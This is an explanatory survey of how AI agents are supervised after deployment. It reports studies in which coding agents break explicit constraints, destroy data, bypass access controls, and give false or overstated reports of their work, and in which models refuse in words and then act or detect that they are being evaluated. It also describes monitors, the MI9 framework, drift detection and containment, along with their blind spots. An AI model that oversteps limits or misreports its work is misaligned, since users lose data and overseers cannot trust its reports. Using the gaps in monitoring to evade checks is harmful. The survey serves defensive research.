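# Lifecycle supervision of AI agents after deployment: what has been proposed and how it is tested

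## What it means to supervise an agent over its whole life

Lifecycle supervision means watching and constraining an AI agent from the time it receives authority to act until it loses that authority. It includes setting the agent's initial permissions, monitoring its work, checking it after its model or tools change, and retiring it. The case for adding this to pre-release testing is that an agent can pass every test and still go wrong in use.

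### An agent and its parts

Suppose a company keeps its software in forty code repositories and has an agent tidy them every night. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions as well as write text. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Here the harness provides a command line, an access token for the site that hosts the code, a file of notes from earlier nights, and a written instruction to delete branches (parallel copies of the code) that nobody has changed for ninety days and never to touch a release branch.

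The model acts through tool calls, such as listing the branches, deleting one, or running the test suite. The harness carries out each call and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. The trajectory is the full sequence of steps and observations in one run.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. For a supervisor, the same model with a more powerful access token is a different agent. The guide also separates the record of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Likewise, the repository agent may finish an overnight run with the message "all tests pass" even though the code does not build.

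Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the agent's user or operator asked for or would endorse, regardless of motive. It includes deleting a release branch because of a misread date, as well as working around a permission. Drift is misalignment that develops gradually, as the agent departs from its approved goal or its earlier pattern of behaviour.

### From creation to retirement

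*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate browsers, desktops, files and terminals, divides an agent's life into four stages according to what each stage shapes. During creation, training data and rewards shape the model's habits, such as which actions it treats as normal and how readily it stops to ask. At deployment, the operator connects the agent to real tools, accounts and permissions. During operation, the agent does live work, reading material that varies in trustworthiness, and its environment may change between a decision and its execution. Maintenance covers changes after release, including changes to the model, the interfaces it uses and any extensions.

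*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) has almost the same list: design, deployment, operation and evolution. Neither list includes retirement, though ordinary software engineering does. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a software lifecycle that ends with retirement, but the survey's own five groups of activities stop at maintenance.

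*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) builds the missing stage into a registry, a catalogue of a company's agents. Each agent moves through five states: draft, approved, published, deprecated and retired. An agent is deprecated when its scores fall, a better version passes the checks, or it has gone too long without a fresh evaluation. It is retired once a grace period has run out, its users have moved elsewhere and it has no active traffic. Other agents can then no longer find it, but its evaluation history stays on file for auditors. For the repository agent, retirement would also have to include revoking the access token, since a forgotten token that still works gives access that nobody is monitoring.

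Kang and Wang tried the scheme on six agents and covered retirement only as a hypothetical case. One of the six passed its first evaluation with a correctness score of 0.80, although the stated minimum was 0.90. The trial shows that such a registry can be built, but it gives little evidence about whether its checks work.

### Where a failure begins and where it shows

The stages are mainly useful for separating the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where someone made it possible. Suppose the repository agent deletes a release branch while in operation. Training may have rewarded finished tasks so heavily that the agent pressed on when a date was ambiguous. The operator may have issued a token that could delete any branch, when the job needed far less access. The instruction about release branches may have dropped out of the agent's working context three hours into the run.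 Or the company may have changed its naming scheme for releases the week before without updating the instructions. Each cause would need a different repair, even though the incident report would look much the same in all four cases.

Chen and colleagues offer a troubleshooting map that works backward from the symptom:

| Stage where the failure begins | How it first looks | Earliest useful controls |
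|---|---|---|
| Creation | Over-eager completion or poor judgement about when to stop, often visible before release | Better training data, safer rewards, checks before release |
| Deployment | Sensible plans coupled to over-broad permissions or the wrong tool | Only the permissions the task needs, isolated environments, safer defaults |
| Operation | Forgotten constraints, poor recovery from errors, pressing on despite uncertainty | Plan previews, checks after actions, approval for high-impact steps |
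| Maintenance | Sudden changes in behaviour after an update, outdated defences | Re-evaluation, fixed versions, review of extensions |

They assign each problem to the earliest stage at which someone introduced it or could have constrained it. For example, the decision to give an agent persistent memory belongs to deployment, misuse of that memory during a run belongs to operation, and a memory fault that follows an update belongs to maintenance.

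The second half of the rule is hard to apply strictly. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion in all four versions of the story, so a strict reader could assign them all to deployment or an earlier stage. Chen and colleagues call the framework a heuristic lens and say it is not a causal model. It is also not based on a count of incidents, so an operator cannot use it to estimate what share of failures begins at each stage. Some of its links are conjecture. The survey describes one of them, that rewarding speed creates a bias towards shortcuts, as an inference that goes beyond the papers it cites.

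### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

Part of the difficulty is that a test can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose the repository agent does something unacceptable in one run out of a thousand, and that runs are independent. A test of 100 runs will then find no failures about 90 per cent of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence against a failure this rare. With one run per repository per night, the agent makes 14,600 runs in a year, and about fifteen of them go wrong.

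The calculation also assumes that the test resembles the agent's actual work. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives several reasons to doubt this. Developers run most evaluations before release in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real interactions. A model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may act differently when they are not. The report collects expert opinion and earlier findings from three workshops and 87 papers, and adds no new measurements.

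Conditions keep changing after release, sometimes in the middle of a task. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic's research agents ran for so long that a software update could arrive while they were working. Anthropic kept the old and new versions running side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one.

Another gap between trial and deployment is the agent's authority. In a trial, the repository agent might work on copies, with a token that gives it access to nothing else. At deployment it receives the real token, and a mistake can delete somebody's work. Chen and colleagues describe this as a change in the object under study, because the same model has a different risk profile once an operator attaches permissions to it. A company can narrow this gap by testing the agent with the exact production settings before deployment, but those tests won't cover changes that someone later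 makes to the settings.

Agent runs are also getting longer than tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes work that unfolds over hours, days or weeks. OpenAI wrote it after pausing internal use of a model whose failures its evaluations had missed. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that approving actions one at a time misses their combined effect. The repository agent, for example, might leak a password through three routine steps: reading a configuration file, later copying a line from it into a test script, and later still publishing the script.

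Tests remain useful after deployment, and some become part of supervision. Anthropic recommends that tasks an agent passes reliably "graduate" into a regression suite, a fixed set of tasks that the team reruns continuously after launch. The pass rate should stay near 100 per cent, so a drop is a sign that something has drifted.

### What a supervisor needs

Any supervisor needs a record of what the agent did, a way to judge that record, the power to intervene, and a way to learn from failures.

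The record is telemetry, the harness's log of the agent's plans, tool calls and results. Products already keep this record. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of twelve agent systems and found that eleven capture tool outputs and nine capture changes to files. Only two clearly refuse to accept a task as complete without checkable evidence such as a passing test run, and one of those is a benchmark, not a product. Users therefore usually have a good log but must trust the agent's claim that the task is complete.

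A monitor is a program or model that reads the agent's behaviour and flags problems. It can check the behaviour against a behavioural contract, which is a machine-checkable statement of what the agent must, may and must not do (for example, "never delete a branch whose name begins with *release*"). It can also rely on a looser question put to a second model, such as whether the run still serves the task.

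Interventions differ mostly in their timing. A gate runs before an action and can block it or send it to a person for approval. Containment comes after a flag and restricts, pauses or shuts down the agent. Chen and colleagues rank the forms of human oversight from weakest to strongest: logging alone, checks after each action, previews of the plan, confirmation of single steps, and mandatory approval for high-impact actions. They advise choosing by how much damage a mistake could do, which often has little to do with how hard the task is, since even an easy task like deleting a branch can do damage.

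The last step in the loop is learning from failures. A team can turn each failure into a new test, or run a replay test, which puts the agent back into past situations where it misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may not repeat the misconduct even without the new safeguards, so a clean replay may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues warn that a detector only helps while it keeps pace with changing interfaces and methods of attack, so teams have to re-test the detector too.

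### Counting a supervisor's mistakes

Three numbers describe how well a monitor does. The miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that the supervisor lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags or blocks. Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that the monitor sees at all. Here is an invented month for the repository agent, with 10,000 tool calls:

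| | Unauthorised calls | Acceptable calls |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the call and flags it | 30 | 199 |
| Monitor reads the call and passes it | 10 | 7,761 |
| Monitor never sees the call | 10 | 1,990 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 |

Coverage is 80 per cent, because the monitor reads 8,000 of the 10,000 calls. Twenty of the fifty unauthorised calls get through, a miss rate of 40 per cent. Testing the monitor only on the calls it reads would give ten misses out of forty, or 25 per cent. Both figures are correct, but only the 40 per cent rate describes the company's exposure. The false alarm rate is 2 per cent.

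Even with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, 199 of the 229 flags are false, because acceptable calls outnumber unauthorised ones by about 200 to 1. Reviewers will therefore find a real problem in roughly one flag in eight. Needless interruptions also become more likely in longer runs. If the monitor raises false alarms on 2 per cent of acceptable calls, independently of each other, a run of 200 such calls has a 98 per cent chance of at least one needless interruption. A figure per call is therefore not directly comparable with a figure per run.

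### How much research goes into it

Ng and colleagues also tried to measure how researchers divide their attention between safety in training and safety in use. They searched the titles of all 28,560 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2023 to 2025 (13,323 at NeurIPS, 7,697 at ICML and 7,540 at ICLR), using four sets of keywords and five classification rules to find and sort the papers on alignment. Of the alignment papers, 58 to 64 per cent were about training-time methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, and 5 to 8 per cent were about deployment-time mechanisms, such as permission systems and monitors. Ng and colleagues put the ratio of training-time to deployment-time work at between 8 and 12 to 1.

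Ng and colleagues give ranges because several of the conference listings they obtained were incomplete, so they report minimum counts with a correction for the missing part. Searching titles is also imprecise, since a paper on monitoring may not mention it in the title. Ng and colleagues chose the keywords themselves, and they wrote the paper to argue that safety belongs in the harness. They concede that the count leaves out documentation, technical reports and demonstration tracks, where several well-known deployment-time tools mainly appeared. The lean towards training is more reliable than the exact multiple, since it appeared at every conference in every year. The multiple also describes only publication at three conferences, not the effort companies put into supervising their products.

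Two surveys of agent research point to related gaps. *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers agents with persistent memory. By its rough count, 112 of the 435 works it covers deal with recovery from failure, 88 with audit, and only 27 with rollback, which means undoing a change already made. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on agent engineering and found many controlled evaluations but much less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation.

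## Observed failures of agents in use

Much of the public evidence about agents in real use comes from programming, because some developers publish their agents' session logs along with their code. A log holds the developer's messages, the agent's replies and many of its tool calls, so researchers can compare what the developer asked for with what the agent did.

### What developers had to correct

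Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and 5,785 from an early release of the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). That dataset collects logs from developers who agreed to public recording. About three in five sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

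Tang and colleagues looked for two kinds of misalignment. In instruction misalignment, the agent fails to do what the developer explicitly asked for. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In intention misalignment, the agent misses what the developer meant. Another developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent built an infinite scroll and described it as pagination, and the developer had to ask how to reach the next page. A behavioural contract can catch a broken instruction by comparing the action with it, but can't catch a misread intention that nobody wrote down.

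A language model (GPT-5.4) read each session whole to find the episodes and quoted the exchanges that showed a breakdown. A second pass removed claims that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. Two human annotators checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 per cent genuine. The model then labelled each episode by its symptoms, often more than one, so the columns below add up to more than 100 per cent.

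| Symptom | All episodes | In editors | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
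| Issuing malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Tang and colleagues attribute 74 per cent of broken constraints, the largest category, to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. Unclear instructions explain little of this category. The 74 per cent figure is approximate because the model's labels for causes matched the human ones only 72 per cent of the time.

In 90.5 per cent of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and in 8.4 per cent the agent damaged the system in a way that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes (0.07 per cent) involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, a developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed its data. The agent then proposed further changes that would have deleted the store again. The split between lost effort and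 reversible damage is rough, because the model agreed with the human annotators on severity only 64 per cent of the time, its lowest agreement on any label.

The low damage also depended on people paying attention. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. In 91 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3 per cent it corrected itself. Baumann and colleagues found the same dependence in a later release of their dataset, with almost 18,000 sessions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns. These developers were supervising the agents by hand, which nobody does for an agent that tidies repositories overnight.

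The rate of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. The trend has several possible causes, because models improved over the same period and more of the sessions moved to the command line. Its direction was the same, however, when Tang and colleagues analysed editor and command-line sessions separately.

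### What the session logs leave out

Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected, so they miss cases where the developer quietly repaired the code or never noticed the problem. About 15 per cent of the records discarded in the second pass, or roughly 2,000, described an action that nobody had requested but that the developer did not object to. Many of those actions may have been welcome, but others may have been overreach that nobody spotted. Unnoticed overreach matters most for supervision, because an automatic monitor adds most where the human misses something.

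*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a failure that went unnoticed for six months. A developer asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer, and the session log would have looked like a success. The developer found out from a $2,400 bill, for a setup that should have cost about $30.

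Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues that users had filed on the public pages of coding tools and models, filtered them with three language models, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations such as deleting files or data, 100 involved bypassing access controls, and 44 exposed secrets such as passwords. In 86 cases the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it produced false evidence, such as an invented log. They rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity.

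That result looks far worse than 11 serious episodes in 16,118, but the two are compatible, because people file public complaints when something has gone badly wrong, while session logs also record small irritations. Neither source shows how likely a given run is to cause serious damage. In both, agents breaking limits and making false claims about their work are among the most common problems, and that agreement is more useful to a designer than either severity figure.

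The logs also contain little unattended work. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds, and 90 per cent of turns end within a minute and a half. The logs are therefore good evidence about supervised programming but weaker evidence about agents that run alone for hours. The developers are also early adopters working in public repositories, so the logs include few company systems with private code and stricter access rules.

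### When the agent's report is wrong

Inaccurate self-reports affect the supervisor as well as the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an unfaithful report as one that contains a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions or results. A claim meets this definition if the records contradict it or if it goes further than they support. The agent need not intend to deceive, and a missing test alone does not make a claim unfaithful.

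Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misdescribed a result, credited evidence to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the contribution that the user wanted updated had not changed. In another, an agent reported that a production service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, based on a real health check of the version from before the fix.

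Admitted cases can't show how common the problem is, because they include only those someone noticed. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of SWE-chat sessions and annotated one report from each. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. One author annotated the reports and another verified the labels. Yang and colleagues say the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for all coding agents. Baumann and colleagues cite a far lower number from the research group Transluce, which found agents overselling their success in 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions. Much of the gap probably comes from the threshold, since Yang and colleagues count a long report as unfaithful even if only one number in it is wrong.

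A controlled test is consistent with the higher figure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve recent models to review sets of files, all small enough to fit in the model's context window. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80 per cent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The tasks were artificial, but the agents ran in working command-line tools, and nobody had told them to cheat or broken their tools.

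A supervisor who approves the repository agent's night of work based on its closing message may well be relying on a wrong message. Asking for evidence may not help, because the evidence can be real but concern something else. The agent with 225 passing tests could have shown the supervisor all 225. Using a second model as the judge can also fail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that model judges treat confident closing language as a sign of completion, and agents that have failed often use such language. AppWorld, one of the test suites in that study, keeps a database that shows independently whether a task is complete. Among agent designs that explicitly announce completion, 76 per cent of failures on AppWorld came with a claim of success.

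The error can also spread. An agent that resumes the work the next day may rely on the report as its record of what happened, and an agent that delegates part of its task to a subagent may pass on the subagent's false report. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. Even when a user catches a false report, correcting it takes time. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, handling the problem took a median of three further user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time.

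Yang and colleagues tested a remedy called FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the log of the agent's earlier actions. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra and a checklist drawn from the admitted cases. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it missed 13 per cent of the unfaithful claims and raised false alarms on about 2 per cent of the faithful ones. The same model, with access to the same log but only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, missed 40 per cent and raised false alarms on about 4 per cent.

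These are good results for a detector, but the checklist and the test reports come from the same dataset, the researchers who built the detector also supplied the correct answers, and the test left out claims that the records could not settle. A company with different tools might see more errors. If the telemetry log omits a subagent's commands, or the agent can edit the log, FaithDetector also has little more to go on than the agent's report.

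### Refusals that do not stop the plan

An agent's statements about what it will do can be as unreliable as its statements about what it has done. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, use "safety drift" for cases in which an agent refuses an unsafe action in words and then moves towards carrying it out. They attribute this to the refusal being only text, which doesn't stop the harness from prompting the model for a next step while the unfinished task remains in the model's context. The next step may be harmless, such as reading a file, but a later one may be unsafe.

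"Operational hallucination" is their term for an agent that loses track of what has already happened and keeps acting as if the task were incomplete. In their example, an agent correctly calculated an average profit, then kept rereading the file and recalculating the number until it ran out of turns. Software engineers call this a livelock, meaning that the program stays busy without making progress.

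The evidence comes from a small pilot in which Yu and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four tasks with a limit of ten turns. Two tasks posed a dilemma (such as falsifying accounts to save jobs), one was plainly malicious, and one was legitimate. The malicious task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six models refused in words, but four of them (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) did not follow through in their actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 held to their refusals. The researchers counted an episode as livelock if it contained three or more identical tool calls in a row. This happened in 5 of 14 dilemma episodes, 3 of 7 malicious ones and 1 of 7 legitimate ones.

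Each model attempted each task once under these conditions, so the counts do not show how often a model would fail on repeated attempts. The models are also old by 2026 standards. The measure of action records a failure whenever the agent makes any tool call after a request it should refuse, even if it only reads a file. Yu and colleagues report that Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o went on to unsafe attempts, but the scores alone do not show how far the other two models went. The team also acknowledges that the score compares words and actions across a whole episode and does not directly measure change over time. The pilot shows that an agent can refuse in words and still go on to act, so refusals should not count as proof of safety. It gives weaker support to the idea of gradual erosion that the word "drift" suggests.

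Against both failures they propose an Action-Aware Supervision Layer, a separate program that sits between the model's request for a tool call and its execution. It has three parts:

- A consistency check compares each requested action with the limits the agent has already stated, and intercepts a contradiction before the harness carries it out.
- A state tracker keeps its own record of results and progress, so that repeated calls with no effect stand out.
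- An abort signal ends the run when either of the other parts finds a problem.

Suppose the repository agent writes that it must not delete a release branch and then requests the deletion. The layer would block the call and end the run, whatever reason the agent gave. The design borrows from control engineering, where a simple, predictable safety controller can override a more capable one that nobody can fully verify.

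Yu and colleagues tested the layer by replaying the recorded safety-drift episodes through their detection rules, without building it into a running agent. The rules flagged every episode before the first action that changed anything, but a high success rate was likely because the rules came from the scoring program they had written to analyse the same experiment. They also claim no false alarms on benign cases, but the experiment had only one benign task. The replay shows that the tool call is a workable place to intervene. It does not show how the layer would perform on unfamiliar tasks, how much it would slow an agent down, or what an agent would do after a block that did not end the run.

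### Long runs, loops and inherited mistakes

Records of use contain some evidence that agents lose track of earlier information in longer sessions. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, drew on 96 sources about how such sessions unfold, 54 of them empirical studies. It describes models that lose earlier context and developers who repeat prompts and patches without getting closer to a solution. Al Hasan and Biswas found 89 incidents in which an agent forgot the state of the project or a constraint from earlier in the session. Neither source measures how fast an agent departs from its goal, so researchers have used simulated workflows to study that.

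*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced failed runs of command-line coding agents and found that the trouble typically began within the first few steps, then often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover. A monitor that looks only for drift from earlier behaviour could miss such a failure, because the earlier behaviour was already wrong. Checking the agent's first assumptions against the project would help more.

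How common a failure appears depends on who is watching, as loops show. Only 2 of Al Hasan and Biswas's 547 incidents involved an agent stuck in a loop. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tested lightweight coding agents, loops without progress or exhausted budgets accounted for 386 of 1,100 unsuccessful runs (35 per cent). The second category is broader, since an agent can use up its budget without looping. Even so, a developer who sees an agent repeating itself will probably interrupt it, whereas an unattended agent continues until something stops it.

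Mistakes can also pass from one session to the next. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from six to fourteen. The true total was ten, and the wrong number was also in a project file available for later work. In a more serious case from Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent relied on a document eight days out of date and tried to overwrite a working production system. Tang and colleagues found misalignment in 52 per cent of sessions that followed a session with misalignment, compared with 34 per cent of those that followed a session without it. Faulty memory, a difficult project or a developer who writes vague requests could all contribute to that difference, and controlled experiments can separate these causes better than logs can. The logs are even less useful for studying model updates, because SpecStory's exports do not record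 which model was running.

These failures start at different stages of an agent's life and leave different traces for a monitor to look for:

| Failure | Stage where it arises | Signal that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Overstepping authority | Deployment, if the operator grants more access than the job needs; operation, if the agent ignores a stated limit | A tool call that breaks a written rule, or a change to files or accounts outside the task |
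| Misreading intent | Operation, usually when the request leaves a choice open | A plan that settles an ambiguous request without a question; an objection in the user's next message |
| Drift over long runs | Operation, sometimes from a wrong assumption in the first few steps | Actions that no longer match the original instruction; constraints missing from the agent's current context |
| False reporting | Operation, when the agent sums up its work; training that rewards claims of success may contribute | A claim with no matching entry in the log, or with evidence from a different file, version or destination |
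| Loops | Operation, especially where the harness sets no stopping condition | Identical tool calls with identical results; rising cost without any change in the project |
| Changes carried through memory or updates | Operation, when the agent saves a wrong note; maintenance, when someone changes the model, tools or instructions | A saved note that conflicts with the current state of the project; a drop in regression-test results after an update |

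## The proposed architectures and how they work

Because these failures leave traces in different places, several groups have proposed architectures that combine many checks. MI9 is the most detailed of the four described here. The other three are a five-layer defence for the open-source agent OpenClaw, a scheme for managing agents in hospitals, and AGENTSAFE.

### How MI9 sets the level of scrutiny

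Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose MI9, a software layer that an organisation adds to the agents it already runs. They worked in the model risk department at Barclays, and many of their examples come from finance. MI9 has six parts, which can be illustrated by a trading agent whose goal is to optimise a portfolio.

The agent starts with a score called the Agency-Risk Index (ARI), which determines how many of the other parts are active and how often they check. An assessor rates the agent from 0 to 3 on twelve capabilities, four in each of three dimensions. Autonomy covers planning, goal-setting, use of resources and authority to decide. Adaptability covers how far the agent changes its strategy, learns from results and adjusts to new environments or people. Continuity covers memory and other state that lasts between sessions. With s(d,c) as the score for capability c in dimension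 d, the formula is:

ARI = 1/3 × Σ (d = 1 to 3) [ 1/12 × Σ (c = 1 to 4) s(d,c) ]

This equals the sum of the twelve scores divided by 36, so the index runs from 0 to 1. Boundaries at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 divide agents into four tiers, with tier 4 at the top. If the trading agent scores 11 out of 12 for autonomy, 9 for adaptability and 9 for continuity, its index is 29/36, or 0.81, which puts it in tier 4. If a human had to approve every action, its score for decision authority might fall from 2 to 0, which would lower the index to exactly 0.75 and move the agent to tier 3.

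Because the formula adds the dimensions together, a low score on one offsets a high score on another. An agent with the maximum score for autonomy but no memory or ability to adapt scores 0.33 and is placed in tier 2, even if it can move millions. Wang and colleagues defend the equal weights by arguing that the three dimensions pose different kinds of problem, but that is arguably a reason to keep the scores separate. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a governance design for financial agents, keeps them separate in a ten-part profile that includes how critical the agent's tools are and whether its actions are reversible. In MI9, the organisation considers financial exposure and reversibility only later, when it decides how to contain an agent.

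Reporting the index to two decimal places also overstates its precision. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the index rises to 0.71 when a customer-support agent begins rewriting refund policies during live chats. The formula cannot produce that value from whole-number scores, since the nearest possible values are 25/36 (0.69) and 26/36 (0.72).

MI9's telemetry then records what the agent does. Cognitive events include setting a goal, starting a plan and reading from memory. Action events include calling tools and requesting permission. Coordination events include messaging other agents, launching a subagent and escalating to a human. An adapter translates the agent's own log into this common format, and a central processor passes each event to the parts of MI9 that use it.

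Wang and colleagues argue that most violations begin with cognitive events, which ordinary system logs don't record. For example, if the trading agent reads an old note and then changes its goal, MI9 can check the change before any trade. However, some agent frameworks expose little more than tool calls, which limits what MI9 can check. The model also writes the recorded goal itself, so the record could be as unreliable as the work reports that Yang and colleagues examined.

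### Permissions and sequences of actions

Conventional access control gives an agent a role at the start of a session and leaves it in place. A trading agent cleared for small retail trades might move on to multi-million-dollar institutional trades without exceeding the permissions of its role. MI9's continuous authorisation re-examines permissions whenever the agent's goal or risk changes significantly, and it can withdraw them during a run. If the agent passes work to a subagent, a matrix sets out which permissions it may hand over, and those permissions expire after a time. By default, MI9 also refuses any change of goal that would move the agent into a higher tier.

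Some rules concern the order of several actions. The trading agent might research the market, consult a client, assess the risk and execute a trade. It has permission for every step, but the bank requires independent approval between the analysis and the trade. MI9 enforces such rules with finite-state machines, which are simple programs that are always in one of a fixed set of states and change state only when a particular event arrives. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rule for bank transfers:

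1. The machine waits in an idle state.
2. When the agent calls the transfer tool, the machine moves to "pending approval" and a 60-second timer starts.
3. If a manager's approval arrives in time, the machine moves to its accepting state and the agent has met the rule.
4. If the timer runs out, the machine can report a violation, which goes to the part of MI9 that handles containment.

The rule can block an unapproved transfer only if the harness holds the transfer until the approval arrives. If the harness sends it immediately, the violation is detected a minute after the money has gone. Wang and colleagues say elsewhere that the engine blocks violations before they are complete, which would require the harness to wait.

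Most patterns contain fewer than ten events, partly so that a person can audit them. The engine discards unfinished patterns when a session ends. Under these settings, which an organisation can change, it would miss a password leak that an agent starts one night and finishes the next.

Events can also reach the engine late or out of order. Wang and colleagues accept that this may cause missed violations but claim that it never causes a false alarm. That claim seems too strong, because if a manager approves a transfer in time but the record of the approval is badly delayed, the engine would presumably report a violation that never happened.

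### Drift and containment

Rules catch only what somebody thought to forbid. To catch gradual change, MI9 builds a baseline of normal behaviour for each goal, since the same agent will reasonably act differently when it optimises a portfolio and when it writes a report for a client. The baseline holds the frequencies of event types, tools and sequences. MI9 compares a sliding window of recent behaviour with the baseline for the current goal, using two statistical tools:

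- For the frequency and order of events, it calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.
- For continuous measures such as response time, it uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain.

With P as the baseline distribution, Q as the recent one and M as the average of the two, the standard definition of the divergence is:

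JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log₂[P(i)/M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂[Q(i)/M(i)]

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose market research normally makes up 60 per cent of the trading agent's tool calls, risk checks 30 per cent and trades 10 per cent. If the recent shares are 60, 10 and 30 per cent, the divergence is only about 0.08, even though the agent has gone from making one trade for every three risk checks to making three trades for every check.

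The alert threshold therefore matters a great deal, and Wang and colleagues do not give a number for it. Their thresholds adapt to how much the agent's behaviour has varied, and stay cautious while a new agent builds up a history. This suits agents whose work varies, but a slow enough drift could widen the range that counts as normal.

If the agent declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only when the agent's behaviour fits the declaration, so an agent can't escape the test by relabelling what it is doing. MI9 treats drift alone as a warning. In one example, a trading agent's position sizes keep departing from the baseline, so MI9 monitors the agent more closely and limits its position size until a person has reviewed the case.

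MI9 has four levels of containment:

1. **Monitoring.** The agent keeps working, but MI9 collects more data and adds human checkpoints for high-risk decisions.
2. **Planning intervention.** The agent may finish its current task but cannot set new goals or start new plans until a person has reviewed it.
3. **Tool restriction.** MI9 withdraws some tools or replaces them with read-only versions.
4. **Execution isolation.** The agent continues in a simulated environment, where tool calls return realistic responses but have no outside effect.

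Shutting the agent down is a last resort, because a trading agent that stops halfway through its work may leave the bank with an unhedged position. Wang and colleagues offer a sample policy for a tier 4 trading agent in a normal market. The policy starts monitoring the agent when it deviates from its strategy by more than two standard deviations, restricts its tools if it accesses an instrument it has no authority to trade, and isolates it if a position exceeds 150 per cent of its limit.

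Isolation would prevent further trades, but a person would still have to deal with the oversized position. Watching an isolated agent is also informative only if the agent does not detect the simulation, and Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected evaluations.

The design assumes that the log captures at least the agent's actions, that events arrive in roughly the right order, and that the organisation can pause the agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 itself could be attacked and that it still needs testing against an adversary. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), which proposes a rival design, observes that MI9 runs at the application level without hardware protection. Someone who took over the host machine could therefore probably disable it.

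### AGENTSAFE and the hospital agent

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) gives more attention than MI9 to what happens before and after a run. The framework, developed at IBM, has nine components. One example is a hospital agent that summarises an assigned patient's record for a clinician.

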